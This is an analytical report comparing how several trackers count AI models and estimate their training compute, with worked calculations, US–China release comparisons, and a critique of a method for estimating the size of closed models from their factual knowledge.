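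The table has no minimum size for a "large" language model. One of the smallest entries, MACE-MP-0 from Cambridge, has 4.69 million parameters. Thompson estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has 10 trillion, about two million times as many. Some entries aren't language models in the usual sense. MACE-MP-0 models the forces between atoms, SleepFM analyses recordings of people asleep, and TimesFM forecasts series of numbers. The table also lists hobby projects, such as mr_chatterbox.

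Thompson also includes models that their developers never released, which he marks with a red symbol. He lists variants separately, so OpenAI's o1 has three rows, for the preview, the announced model and the version dated December 17, 2024. Epoch prefers to list one version per family, so it would usually have a single entry for such a group.

Thompson's table starts in 2017 with the original transformer, so it leaves out nearly seventy years that Epoch covers, though sparsely. His total is less than a quarter of Epoch's, but the gap is probably much smaller for language models of the past few years.

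### What is a "large model" in China?

The reports of the 3,755 figure don't define "large model", and they use different terms. Xinhua refers to large AI models, while Yicai Global refers to large language models. The usual Chinese term, 大模型, means "big model". CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a research report on the AI industry, uses a longer term for language models and also discusses large models that work with images, so "language" was probably added in English.

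CAICT's count of 1,509 models for China can't come from the official register. China had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, according to Bu (2025). Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) puts the city's registered models at over 200, or 30 percent of the country's, which implies about 670 nationwide in January 2026. CAICT's count had reached 1,509 six months earlier.

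Even with registered applications added, the total is below 1,509. Beijing had 147 of these, and its models and applications together made up 35 percent of the national total, which was therefore about 1,000. So the count of 1,509 must include models that were never registered, or several versions of some that were.

A minimum size doesn't explain the number either. Beijing Review (2024) reported more than 100 Chinese models with over a billion parameters. China Daily (2024) reported in July that CAICT had counted 1,328 models worldwide, 36 percent of them (about 480) from China. Either most of those 480 had fewer than a billion parameters, or the two counts used different rules for versions and families.

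The most important question is whether the total includes models adapted for one industry, and the evidence is only indirect. CAICT's world total nearly tripled between July 2024 and July 2025. Yet CAICT reported in January 2026 that the number of base models, the general-purpose ones that others adapt, was still shrinking and that markedly fewer companies were actively developing them. The same report discusses specialised models for steel, metals, power and telecoms. If the number of base models fell while the total grew so much, adapted models probably account for much of the growth.

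Thompson's page has a separate list of Chinese models, including ChatLaw for legal questions, MathGPT from the tutoring company TAL, and ChatABC from the Agricultural Bank of China. If a tracker gives one entry to every bank, hospital and school with its own model, its count can reach the thousands even if those models are built on few new base models.

CAICT does define its terms elsewhere. In a footnote to the January report, it says that its figure for large-model use on public clouds covers outside customers and excludes the cloud companies' own business. A similar footnote to the 3,755 would answer most of these questions. Without one, the figure is best read as a count of everything announced as a large model.

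### Millions of repositories

Hugging Face's total is so much higher because it counts repositories, which are folders of files that anyone with an account can upload. Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). theCUBE Research gives 2.43 million for January 2026 and 2.96 million for August.

That is more than 2,000 new repositories a day. CAICT's world total grew by about six models a day between its 2024 and 2025 announcements. Epoch's grew by about one a day between June and November 2026, and some of those additions may have been old models.

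Many repositories on Hugging Face contain a model that is already there in another form. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 repositories derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, about 5 percent of everything on the site. Some are new fine-tuned models, and others are conversions into a different file format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the same data, counts 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer. Alibaba's Qwen team published 54 of them.

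According to theCUBE Research, 85.6 percent of repositories have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5 percent account for 99.2 percent of all downloads. But 1.5 percent of 2.96 million is still about 44,000 repositories, twelve times the size of Epoch's database.

Some reports treat the number of repositories on Hugging Face as a count of the world's models. TechInsights' *Global AI Model Trends 2025* (2025) projected 2.5 million AI models worldwide by the end of that year, based on registrations at Hugging Face. This was close to the actual number of repositories, but that number includes thousands of copies and leaves out every closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. TechInsights also reports that 404,464 models, or 62 percent, were for language. That implies a total of about 650,000, so its breakdown by field apparently covers only about a quarter of the 2.5 million.

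OECD.AI also takes its data on models from Hugging Face. Its methodological note, *Hugging Face*, describes collecting the records through the site's API. OECD.AI's charts of models therefore show what people have uploaded to the site.

### One example

Alpaca, GPT-5 and ESM3 are very different models. Alpaca is a small model that Stanford researchers made in 2023 by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. GPT-5 is OpenAI's closed flagship model. ESM3 is a protein model from EvolutionaryScale, and its largest version has 98 billion parameters.

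| Source of the count | Alpaca 7B | GPT-5 | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all models | Qualifies | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Epoch AI, notable models | Depends on citations or historical significance | Qualifies through use | Depends on cost or performance |
| Models Table | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Ecosystem Graphs | Fits, with a link to LLaMA | Fits | Fits |
| Hugging Face | Once for every uploaded copy | Not counted | Once for every uploaded copy |
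| CAICT | Unclear | Very likely, in counts after its release | Unclear |

Alpaca shows how much the notable label can depend on judgement. It cost far less than $1 million to train and was never a mass-market product, so it would have to qualify on its citations or its influence. Other groups soon copied its method, but Epoch's staff would have to decide whether that was enough influence. The AI Index uses Epoch's list, so their decision would also determine whether Alpaca counted as notable there.

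Every tracker except Hugging Face would count GPT-5 as a model. Hugging Face doesn't list it because OpenAI hasn't released the files, but it does count gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's small open models, and every modified copy that a hobbyist uploads. CAICT published its 2025 total shortly before GPT-5 came out, but its January 2026 report puts GPT-5.2 among the leading large language models, so a later count would surely include the GPT-5 family.

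Thompson probably lists ESM3 because its design is close to that of a language model, with proteins in place of sentences. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's far better-known system for predicting the shapes of proteins, easily passes Epoch's citation test but isn't in his Models Table.

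## Does the United States or China release more models?

The United States leads in every count of notable models, while China leads in CAICT's much larger count of everything announced as a large model. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives the United States 61 notable models for 2023 and China 15. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 40 and 15 for 2024. Stanford HAI has published two sets of figures for 2025, one with 50 models for the United States and 30 for China, and the other with 59 and 35.

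The table adds two more counts, one of foundation models and one of all models in Epoch AI's database, notable or not. China's share is its number of models divided by the total in the same count.

| What the source counted | Period | United States | China | China's share | Date of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models (AI Index, 2024 edition) | 2023 | 61 | 15 | 17% | Published 2024 |
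| Foundation models (AI Index, from Ecosystem Graphs) | 2023 | 109 | 20 | 13% | Published 2024 |
| Notable models (AI Index, 2025 edition) | 2024 | 40 | 15 | 25% | March 17, 2025 |
| Notable models (AI Index 2026, chapter) | 2025 | 50 | 30 | 32% | February 12, 2026 |
| Notable models (AI Index 2026, full report) | 2025 | 59 | 35 | 34% | April 22, 2026 |
| All models (Epoch AI) | 1950 to January 2025 | 1,748 for all countries except China | 485 | 22% | January 7, 2025 |
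| Large models (CAICT) | All years to July 2025 | 2,246 for all countries except China | 1,509 | 40% | July 2025 |

### What the Chinese total supports

CAICT's count is a running total, so the number of models China released in a year has to be worked out from the change between two totals. China had about 480 large models in July 2024 and added roughly 1,030 over the next twelve months, while all other countries together added about 1,400. Epoch's list has 35 notable Chinese models for all of 2025, about one for every 30 that CAICT added in its twelve-month period.

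China Daily reports that China ranked first in CAICT's count. To lead, the United States would have needed at least 1,510 of the 2,246 models from outside China, or 67 percent. That share is conceivable, but given the ranking, CAICT presumably found fewer US models.

The count may cover China more completely than other countries. Company figures released with it show that China had over 5,100 of the world's 35,000 AI companies, about 15 percent, but the count gives China 40 percent of the models. That works out at three models for every ten companies in China and fewer than one for every ten elsewhere. Chinese companies may announce models four times as often as companies elsewhere. But a Chinese institute may also find Chinese models more easily than models from Canada or Brazil, in which case China's share is too high.

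There doesn't seem to be a newer count of models, as the CAICT figures that China Daily reported in August 2026 didn't include one. In October the financial columnist 星空下的烤包子 (2026) wrote in *AI大模型* that there were 1,509 Chinese large models "as of July 2026". This is almost certainly the 2025 figure with a new date, because the total had been growing by nearly three models a day and is unlikely to have stopped for a year. The column also gives a figure of 988 for registered generative AI services, more than three times the 302 registered by the end of 2024.

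CAICT's count is good evidence that Chinese organisations announce a great many models. But it probably includes hundreds that adapt an existing model to one industry, so it doesn't reliably indicate how many are advanced.

### Foundation models in 2023

The United States has a larger lead in Ecosystem Graphs. Of the 149 foundation models it recorded for 2023, the United States had 109, China 20 and the United Kingdom 8. That is more than five American models for each Chinese one, compared with four to one for notable models in the same year. Counting from 2019, the United States had 182 foundation models and China 30.

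Stanford HAI warns that Ecosystem Graphs may underreport models from China and South Korea. CAICT had counted about 480 Chinese models by July 2024. Even if most of those were minor, the Ecosystem Graphs count of 20 looks low for 2023, when Chinese companies were rushing to release rivals to ChatGPT. Smaller countries' figures also depend heavily on which list is used. France has eight notable models for 2023 but only one foundation model, while the United Kingdom has four notable models and eight foundation models. Errors of this size wouldn't erase the American lead in 2023, but the exact ratio isn't reliable.

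### Why the AI Index has two figures for 2025

The separately published chapter of the 2026 AI Index gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models, while Stanford HAI's web page for the same chapter gives 59 and 35 without explaining the difference. The figures differ because they come from different snapshots of Epoch's data. The chapter uses a snapshot from February 12, 2026, while a footnote to the full report dates its snapshot to April 22. Both versions describe the rule for assigning models to countries in the same words, so a change of rule is not the cause.

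Stanford HAI released the report on April 13, according to its *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), so the full report now online contains data from nine days after the launch. Stanford HAI must have replaced the original file, and copies of the chapter with the old figures kept circulating.

New models explain only part of the increase, as the charts in the two versions show.

| Notable models for 2025 | February 12 snapshot | April 22 snapshot | Change |
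|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 95 | 102 | +7 |
| United States | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| China | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Other countries shown | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Sum of the country figures | 89 | 107 | +18 |

Between February and April, the number of models rose by seven, but the country figures rose by a total of 18. New models alone could explain that only if each came from two or three countries. In February, the country figures added up to six fewer than the number of models, so at least six models had no country on the chart. By April, they added up to five more. Epoch's staff probably filled in missing countries for models already on the list. The company figures fit this explanation, as OpenAI gained one model, Google two, Meta one and Nvidia one between the two snapshots, which accounts for five of the nine additional American models.

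The United States has 1.67 times as many models as China in the February snapshot and 1.69 times as many in the April snapshot, so the choice of snapshot hardly affects the comparison. A writer who wants the number of models should use the April counts, 59 for the United States and 35 for China, and give the date.

### Did releases fall or double?

Both versions of the 2026 report state that the number of new notable models fell in all major geographic areas in 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) drew on the same database but reported that China's count had doubled, from 15 to 30, while America's "grew more modestly".

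Stanford HAI compared 2024 and 2025 within one snapshot of Epoch's data. The Next Web compared the new figure for 2025 with the previous edition's figure for 2024. Epoch had since added many models to its 2024 count, as the yearly totals in successive editions show.

| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 chapter (February) | 2026 full report (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 | 119 |
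| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 95 | 102 |

In the February snapshot, the total falls 3 percent, from 98 models in 2024 to 95 in 2025. Based on the first figure published for each year, it rises 56 percent, from 61 to 95. The results differ only because Epoch added 37 models to its 2024 count after the 2025 edition came out.

China's figure for 2024 must have risen too. The 2026 charts give national numbers only for 2025, but if releases fell in both countries that year, as the report states, the February snapshot must have had at least 51 American and 31 Chinese models for 2024. China's 2024 figure had therefore risen from 15 to at least 31, compared with 30 for 2025, and America's 2024 figure had risen by at least 11. Together, these increases account for at least 27 of the 37 added models and leave at most ten for other countries, so the numbers are consistent.

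Stanford HAI's method undercounts models from the newest year because Epoch has had less time to find them. By February 2026, Epoch had had more than 13 months to find models from the end of 2024, but only six weeks to find those from the end of 2025. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI reported a fall from 105 models to 61 and suggested causes such as larger training runs and the difficulty of developing new approaches. A year later, the fall for the same period was from 119 to 98, less than half as large, so part of the fall first reported was due to a delay in data collection.

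The Next Web's comparison avoids this problem, perhaps by accident, because its figure for each year dates from within three months of that year's end. It is still not a fair test, because Epoch has made a special effort to find Chinese models and seems to have raised its citation threshold at some point. Some of the doubling therefore probably reflects better searching.

The rules may also explain why some older totals fell. The number of notable models for 2018 dropped from 51 in the 2025 edition to 37 in the 2026 edition, and the totals for 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020 fell by smaller amounts. A higher citation threshold would remove some older models, though Epoch could also have reclassified them for other reasons.

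The April version's text still describes a decline, but its charts show the total rising from 98 to 102. The text could still be correct if the chart omits at least five models from 2024, which is possible because the chart sorts models by type of access and Epoch hasn't recorded that for every model. The national figures make the claim even less plausible. For both countries to have declined, 2024 would need at least 60 American and 36 Chinese models, or 96 of the year's 98 before allowing for joint projects. Most likely, Stanford HAI updated the numbers and left the old sentence in place.

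China's output of notable models in 2025 was probably similar to the year before or somewhat higher. The figure for 2025 should keep rising. Between their first and second appearances in the AI Index, the total for 2023 grew by 18 percent and the total for 2024 by 61 percent. Similar growth would raise the total for 2025 from 95 to between 112 and 153, so the next edition may well show an increase over 2024.

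### Which country gets the credit

The AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there. A model by researchers at Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing counts once for the United States and once for China. In the 2023 data, the counts for the ten leading countries add up to 109, although there were only 89 models.

The Index counts a joint model once for each country, which lowers the ratio between their totals but doesn't change the difference. Suppose American institutions produce 40 models alone, Chinese institutions produce 10 alone, and they produce 10 together. The Index would show 50 for the United States and 20 for China, a difference of 30 and a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Without the joint models, the difference would still be 30, but the ratio would be 4 to 1.

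Double counting had a larger effect in 2023 than it does now. Companies and universities collaborated on 21 notable models that year, compared with five in 2025. The country figures for 2024 add up to 62 for 61 models, so almost no models were counted twice.

The rule also seems to work differently for large companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the Index includes its models among Google's 14 for 2025, but it lists only one model for the United Kingdom that year. If one British author were always enough to count a model as British, the UK figure would surely be higher. Companies also announce many models without a conventional paper, and the Index presumably assigns those to the company's home country.

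Epoch AI used a different rule when it compared the growth of Chinese and other models. It classed a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it was headquartered in China, and grouped all other models together. A joint American and Chinese model counted only as Chinese. A model that an American company developed at a laboratory in Beijing would count as non-Chinese. The figures from that analysis aren't directly comparable with those in the AI Index, even though both use Epoch's data.

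These rules all assign a model to a country without regard to where its base model came from. If an American university fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models and Epoch lists the result as notable, it counts toward the US total.

### Are Chinese models missing from Epoch's list?

Epoch used its full database for the comparison because Chinese models "have been less likely to be notable historically". After removing incomplete records, it had 2,233 models, of which 485 were Chinese. The other 1,748 include British, French, Canadian and Korean models as well as American ones, so these figures don't directly compare China with the United States.

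Some Chinese models are in the database but fail the test for notability, and others may be missing from it. Epoch's staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites, and they accept that coverage of China may be worse despite their extra work. They expect few gaps among the models that used the most computing power, since those attract the most attention. The 2025 AI Index gives a similar warning about countries that receive less coverage and asks readers to report missing models.

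For China to pass the United States in the April data, Epoch would need to find 25 more notable Chinese models for 2025 and no more American ones. China's figure for 2024 apparently rose by at least 16 in under a year, so an increase of 25 is conceivable. But the American figure rose by at least 11 over the same period. Better coverage tends to add models for both countries, and it would probably narrow the American lead without ending it.

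*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, also gives a broad count. It puts the American total at close to 2,000 models by 2025, nearly seven times the 2018 level, and reports that China's grew 22-fold. Whether China caught up depends on its starting count, which would have to have been about 90 models in 2018 for it to reach 2,000. The American total is consistent with the size of Epoch's full database, so it may not be independent evidence.

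### Release habits and use

A few companies have a large effect on the national figures. OpenAI accounts for 20 of the 59 American models in the April data, and Alibaba for 11 of the 35 Chinese ones. Between the 2025 edition and the February 2026 snapshot, OpenAI's yearly count rose by 12, from 7 to 19, while the count for the whole United States rose by 10, from 40 to 50. A company that releases several versions a year can raise its country's count more than a company that releases one much better model.

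The number of releases also shows little about how many people use a country's models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 leading open models worldwide, using Hugging Face downloads among other measures. (The similarity to China's 1,509 is a coincidence.) Total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025, and by March 2026 the gap was more than 400 million.

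That finding is compatible with an American lead in notable releases, because closed models don't count toward a country's downloads, however many people use them. Of the 102 notable models from 2025, 47 were available through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model without downloading it.

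## How does each tracker arrive at a training compute figure?

Only Epoch AI and Alan Thompson estimate the training compute of individual models. Epoch publishes its estimates and the calculations behind many of them. Thompson's estimates are in his paid table, so readers of his free table have to calculate their own.

### Epoch's methods

If a developer publishes a compute figure, Epoch AI copies it. Otherwise, its staff estimate the figure, either by counting operations or from the hardware used. They prefer counting when they have enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization.

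The general formula for counting operations is:

training compute = 3 × operations in one forward pass × training examples × epochs

A forward pass is one run of an example through the network, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation because the computer has to work out how the error depends on each layer's weights and, separately, on its inputs. For a language model, the formula shortens to 6 × parameters × tokens.

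The shorter formula assumes that every parameter is used in a multiplication. In the 2017 transformer, about 62 million of the 213 million parameters are in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and the computer only looks these up. Epoch calculated that model's training compute layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shorter formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, more than a third too high. In today's large models, these tables hold a much smaller share of the parameters, so the error is usually minor.

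Many image networks need the layer-by-layer count because they apply the same small filter all over an image and so use each parameter thousands of times. Epoch AI's instructions for these networks contain a mistake. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* has the right formula in its table of layers, where the number of operations depends on the size of the filter, but a worked example on the same page uses the size of the image instead. The example gives about 10¹² operations for a layer that needs 1.6 × 10⁸, which makes the estimate for the whole training run about 700 times too large. Epoch's newer documentation has the wrong formula in its table. Language models aren't affected, and Epoch's staff may never have used the wrong formula for a real record, but anyone who follows the instructions for an older vision model should check the result.

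The hardware method uses a different formula:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of each chip × utilization

OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of V100 time to train. Epoch multiplied that by 86,400 seconds in a day, a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a utilization of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Two of those inputs were guesses. One was the number format, meaning how many bits the chips used to store each number, which OpenAI hadn't published. Chips run much faster with shorter formats. Epoch assumed 16 bits because a large company would probably have used them by 2020. In Epoch's sample of papers from 2021, the average chip peaked at 65 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 366 trillion with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess can change an estimate more than fivefold.

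The other guessed input was utilization. Epoch's guide suggests 30 percent for large language models when no better estimate is available, but it lists reported rates from 25 percent for GPT-3 to 56.5 percent for Google's LaMDA. With the default, Epoch would have estimated LaMDA's compute at just over half the true figure.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch can estimate the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch's staff take other models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute. They then find the amount of compute at which the curve matches the score of the model they are estimating. They do this for many benchmarks, check how well the curves predict scores left out of the fit, and combine the result with anything they know about the developer's chips.

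This method overestimates compute for a model whose developer has found a more efficient way to train. For leading language models from 2024, Epoch therefore fitted the curves only to models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or better. Reasoning training makes the problem worse. Epoch's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with less than 10 percent more compute. Applying a curve based on older models to o1's score would vastly overestimate that increase.

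Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, because it derived the estimates from those scores. A database column records the method behind each figure, so users can filter these estimates out.

Epoch labels each record Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning it is 90 percent confident that the true value is within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, of the recorded one.

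### Llama 2-70B worked both ways

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 2-70B for Epoch to use both main methods. Meta's chips, Nvidia A100s, ran for 1,720,320 chip-hours. Epoch's notes give this hardware calculation:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 = 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

Counting operations instead, from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 9 percent higher than the hardware estimate. Utilization alone could explain the gap, because 0.40 was an assumption and a rate of 0.435 would make the two figures equal. Over the usual range of utilization, from 0.3 to 0.5, the hardware method gives 5.8 × 10²³ to 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, a range that includes the figure from counting operations. That figure is probably the better estimate, since Meta published both the parameter count and the token count.

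Epoch AI also records a utilization of 0.4191975 for this model, which is exactly 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP divided by what the chips could have done at a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch seems to have chosen 8.1 × 10²³, about midway between its two estimates, and then calculated the utilization from it. Multiplying the chip-hours by the peak speed and this utilization therefore gives 8.1 × 10²³ again, which is not a third, independent estimate.

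Choosing the right chip-hours figure matters more than any of this. Meta also published a total of 3.3 million chip-hours for the whole Llama 2 family, and using that total would nearly double the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model, to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Thompson's estimates

Thompson starts from a model's size. When the developer hasn't published it, he estimates it from clues such as prices, benchmark scores, chip supplies and what his contacts tell him, and compares the result with open models of known size.

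These clues don't all point to the same quantity. Price is evidence about a model's active parameters, which mainly determine the cost of running it, but the free table lists total parameters. Profit margins also vary widely between companies, so Thompson treats price as only one clue among several.

His best evidence for the method is that he listed Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters months before xAI's chief executive confirmed that number. But Grok 4 builds on the same underlying model as Grok 3, so this is closer to one correct estimate than two.

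The token counts are less certain than the sizes because Thompson derives them from the sizes. He multiplies the number of parameters by a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts the result using what the lab has said about its compute, training time, hardware and data. Typical ratios have changed a lot. Researchers recommended about 1.7 tokens per parameter in 2020 and 20 in 2022, and one small model from 2026 was trained on 80,000. Even among the recent large models he uses for comparison, the ratio ranges from about 20 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to more than 250 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

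An error in size therefore affects compute twice. Suppose Thompson lists a 1-trillion-parameter model at 2 trillion parameters and assumes 20 tokens per parameter. He will list 40 trillion tokens when the true size would give 20 trillion. Both inputs are doubled, so the compute figure is four times too high. His adjustments should reduce this error, but the free table doesn't show how large those adjustments were.

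### Total and active parameters

Readers of the free *Models Table* can estimate a dense model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and then by six, because a dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, but the table lists only the total, so the same calculation can give a figure that is far too high.

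DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active, and Thompson lists 33 trillion training tokens. The two calculations are:

6 × 1.6 trillion × 33 trillion = 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The first figure is about 33 times the second and would be right only if every token had passed through every expert, which the design avoids. The table below repeats the calculation for other models using Thompson's sizes and token counts, with Llama 2-70B for comparison.

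| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP from total | FLOP from active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 30 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.2 × 10²³ | 23 |
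| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 13 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 6 |
| Llama 2-70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1 |

The error from using total instead of active parameters depends only on the ratio between them, so better token counts wouldn't reduce it. Because that ratio varies between models, the error can change how they rank by compute. Using total parameters makes gpt-oss-20b appear to have taken about twice as much compute as Llama 2-70B, when it took about a third as much, if Thompson's token count is right.

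The free table marks which models are mixtures of experts, so readers know when to be careful. Some model names include the active parameter count. Many closed models have no public count, so anyone calculating their compute from the free table has to guess the number.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) offers another way to estimate the size of closed models, by testing their factual knowledge. A capable model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but it has to store facts such as the year an obscure museum opened. Earlier research found that language models can hold roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that reliably recalls a great many obscure facts must have enough parameters to store them.

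Li compiled a test of 1,400 questions, divided into seven tiers of 200 from well known to very obscure. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and ask for details such as the founding years of universities, journals and bridges. In 345 more, the question is what a particular computer scientist works on, and the answer must include a paper, colleague or institution as proof. The other 97 are manual or supplementary additions.

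Each question's tier depends on which of six models, ordered from smallest to largest, answer it correctly. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model gets it right and the second doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that all six get wrong. Another AI model marks the answers, and the overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

Li then gave the test to open models of known size and fitted a straight line:

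score = a × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + b

In the first version of the paper, which used 89 open models, a was 0.147 and b was 0.132. A closed model that scores 57.3 percent would then have 10^((0.573 − 0.132) ÷ 0.147) billion parameters, or 1 trillion. Because the scale is logarithmic, a one-point increase in the percentage score raises the estimate by 17 percent, and a five-point increase doubles it.

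The line fits the open models well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that size accounts for) of 0.917. Li also removed each model in turn, refitted the line to the rest and estimated the size of the missing one. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.59, and the 90 percent interval extended by a factor of 3 in each direction. For an estimate of 2 trillion parameters, that interval runs from about 0.7 to 6 trillion.

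Two critics reran Li's code and published the results on the forum LessWrong as *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. The first version took marks off for wrong answers, so a model that guessed badly could get a negative score in a tier. The critics found that the code changed these negative scores to zero, although according to the paper they were kept. This raised small models' scores most, since they guess wrongly more often. The line became flatter as a result, so each additional point at the top stood for many more parameters.

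The critics also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly because several researchers shared a name. After they fixed both problems, R² fell to 0.815 and the interval widened to a factor of 5.7 in each direction. The estimates for the largest closed models fell from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. The critics don't trust the lower figure either, and present it as evidence of how sensitive the method is.

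Li accepted most of this. He replied that he had produced the paper, code and website with AI agents in about four days, without review. When he tried other combinations of scoring rules and calibration models, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He had picked the published combination because it fitted the open models best. But the critics found a milder penalty that fitted them slightly better, with an R² of 0.925, yet gave estimates for closed models that seemed too low. So a good fit to open models doesn't show which settings are right for closed ones. Li concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" for now.

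His revised paper drops the penalty, which also removes the problem of negative scores. It leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and uses 93 open models. R² is 0.910 and the typical error is a factor of 1.48. The 90 percent interval is a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so the top of the range is about ten times the bottom. Li acknowledges that this range is wider than the uncertainty in estimates based on prices and speed.

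The interval probably understates the uncertainty for the largest models, because only two of the open models used in the fit are big enough to support estimates above about 1 trillion parameters. When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that guesses wrongly. Cautious models therefore look smaller than they are, so Li treats the results for heavily safety-trained models as lower limits.

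One of Li's findings held up in every check the critics ran. Among open models of the same size, newer ones know no more obscure facts than older ones. This gives the test an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, whose scores improve quickly as training methods do. On GPQA Diamond, according to Li, models of a given size gain about two points a month. (Some of that gain may come from training on more tokens, so it doesn't all reflect better methods.)

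But the test estimates total parameters. Among mixture-of-experts models, total size accounts for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active size for 41 percent. The critics think the narrow range of active sizes in the sample partly explains this gap. A compute estimate needs the numbers of active parameters and tokens, and the test estimates neither. Using Li's total sizes in the formula would repeat the DeepSeek-V4-Pro mistake.

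### What counts as training compute

Even a developer with perfect records has to decide which operations to count. The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers need them because the EU's AI Act places additional obligations on those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

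In an annex, the European Commission (2025) gives the same two formulas as Epoch, one based on hardware and one on counting operations. This is probably not a coincidence, because *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the Commission's research centre on how to measure compute, and one of its four co-authors was Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla. The paper recommended including by default all computation that directly updates the parameters of the finished model.

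**Multiply-adds.** Epoch counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The Commission doesn't discuss this, but its formulas assume the same.

Both count every operation equally, whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers. The number format still matters in the hardware method, because the calculation has to use the chip's peak speed for the format the developer used.

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** Both trackers include later training as well as pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Epoch AI estimates that this stage took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. An estimate based only on parameters and pre-training tokens would therefore be 17 percent too low.

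**Base models.** Epoch includes the base model's training compute in a fine-tuned model's total, and the Commission likewise includes the training behind any existing weights that a developer builds on. A fine-tuned version of Llama 2-70B therefore starts at roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, however little compute the fine-tuning used. This is reasonable for comparing individual models, but adding up Epoch's compute column would count the same base model again for every fine-tuned version in the database.

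**Discarded runs.** Epoch measures the compute used to train the final version of a model, and the Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments and exploratory research, so neither figure shows the total compute used to develop the model.

**Synthetic data.** The clearest difference between Epoch and the Commission is how they treat text written by another model, which developers often use for training. Epoch leaves out the compute used to generate this text. The Commission includes it unless the text is publicly accessible, and also counts the compute used for text the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

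**Teacher models.** In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. The Commission doesn't require developers to include the compute that trained the teacher. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) records that the Commission's draft did count it. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, took about 3 percent of the compute that had trained its teacher, BERT. Including BERT's training compute would make DistilBERT's figure more than 30 times higher.

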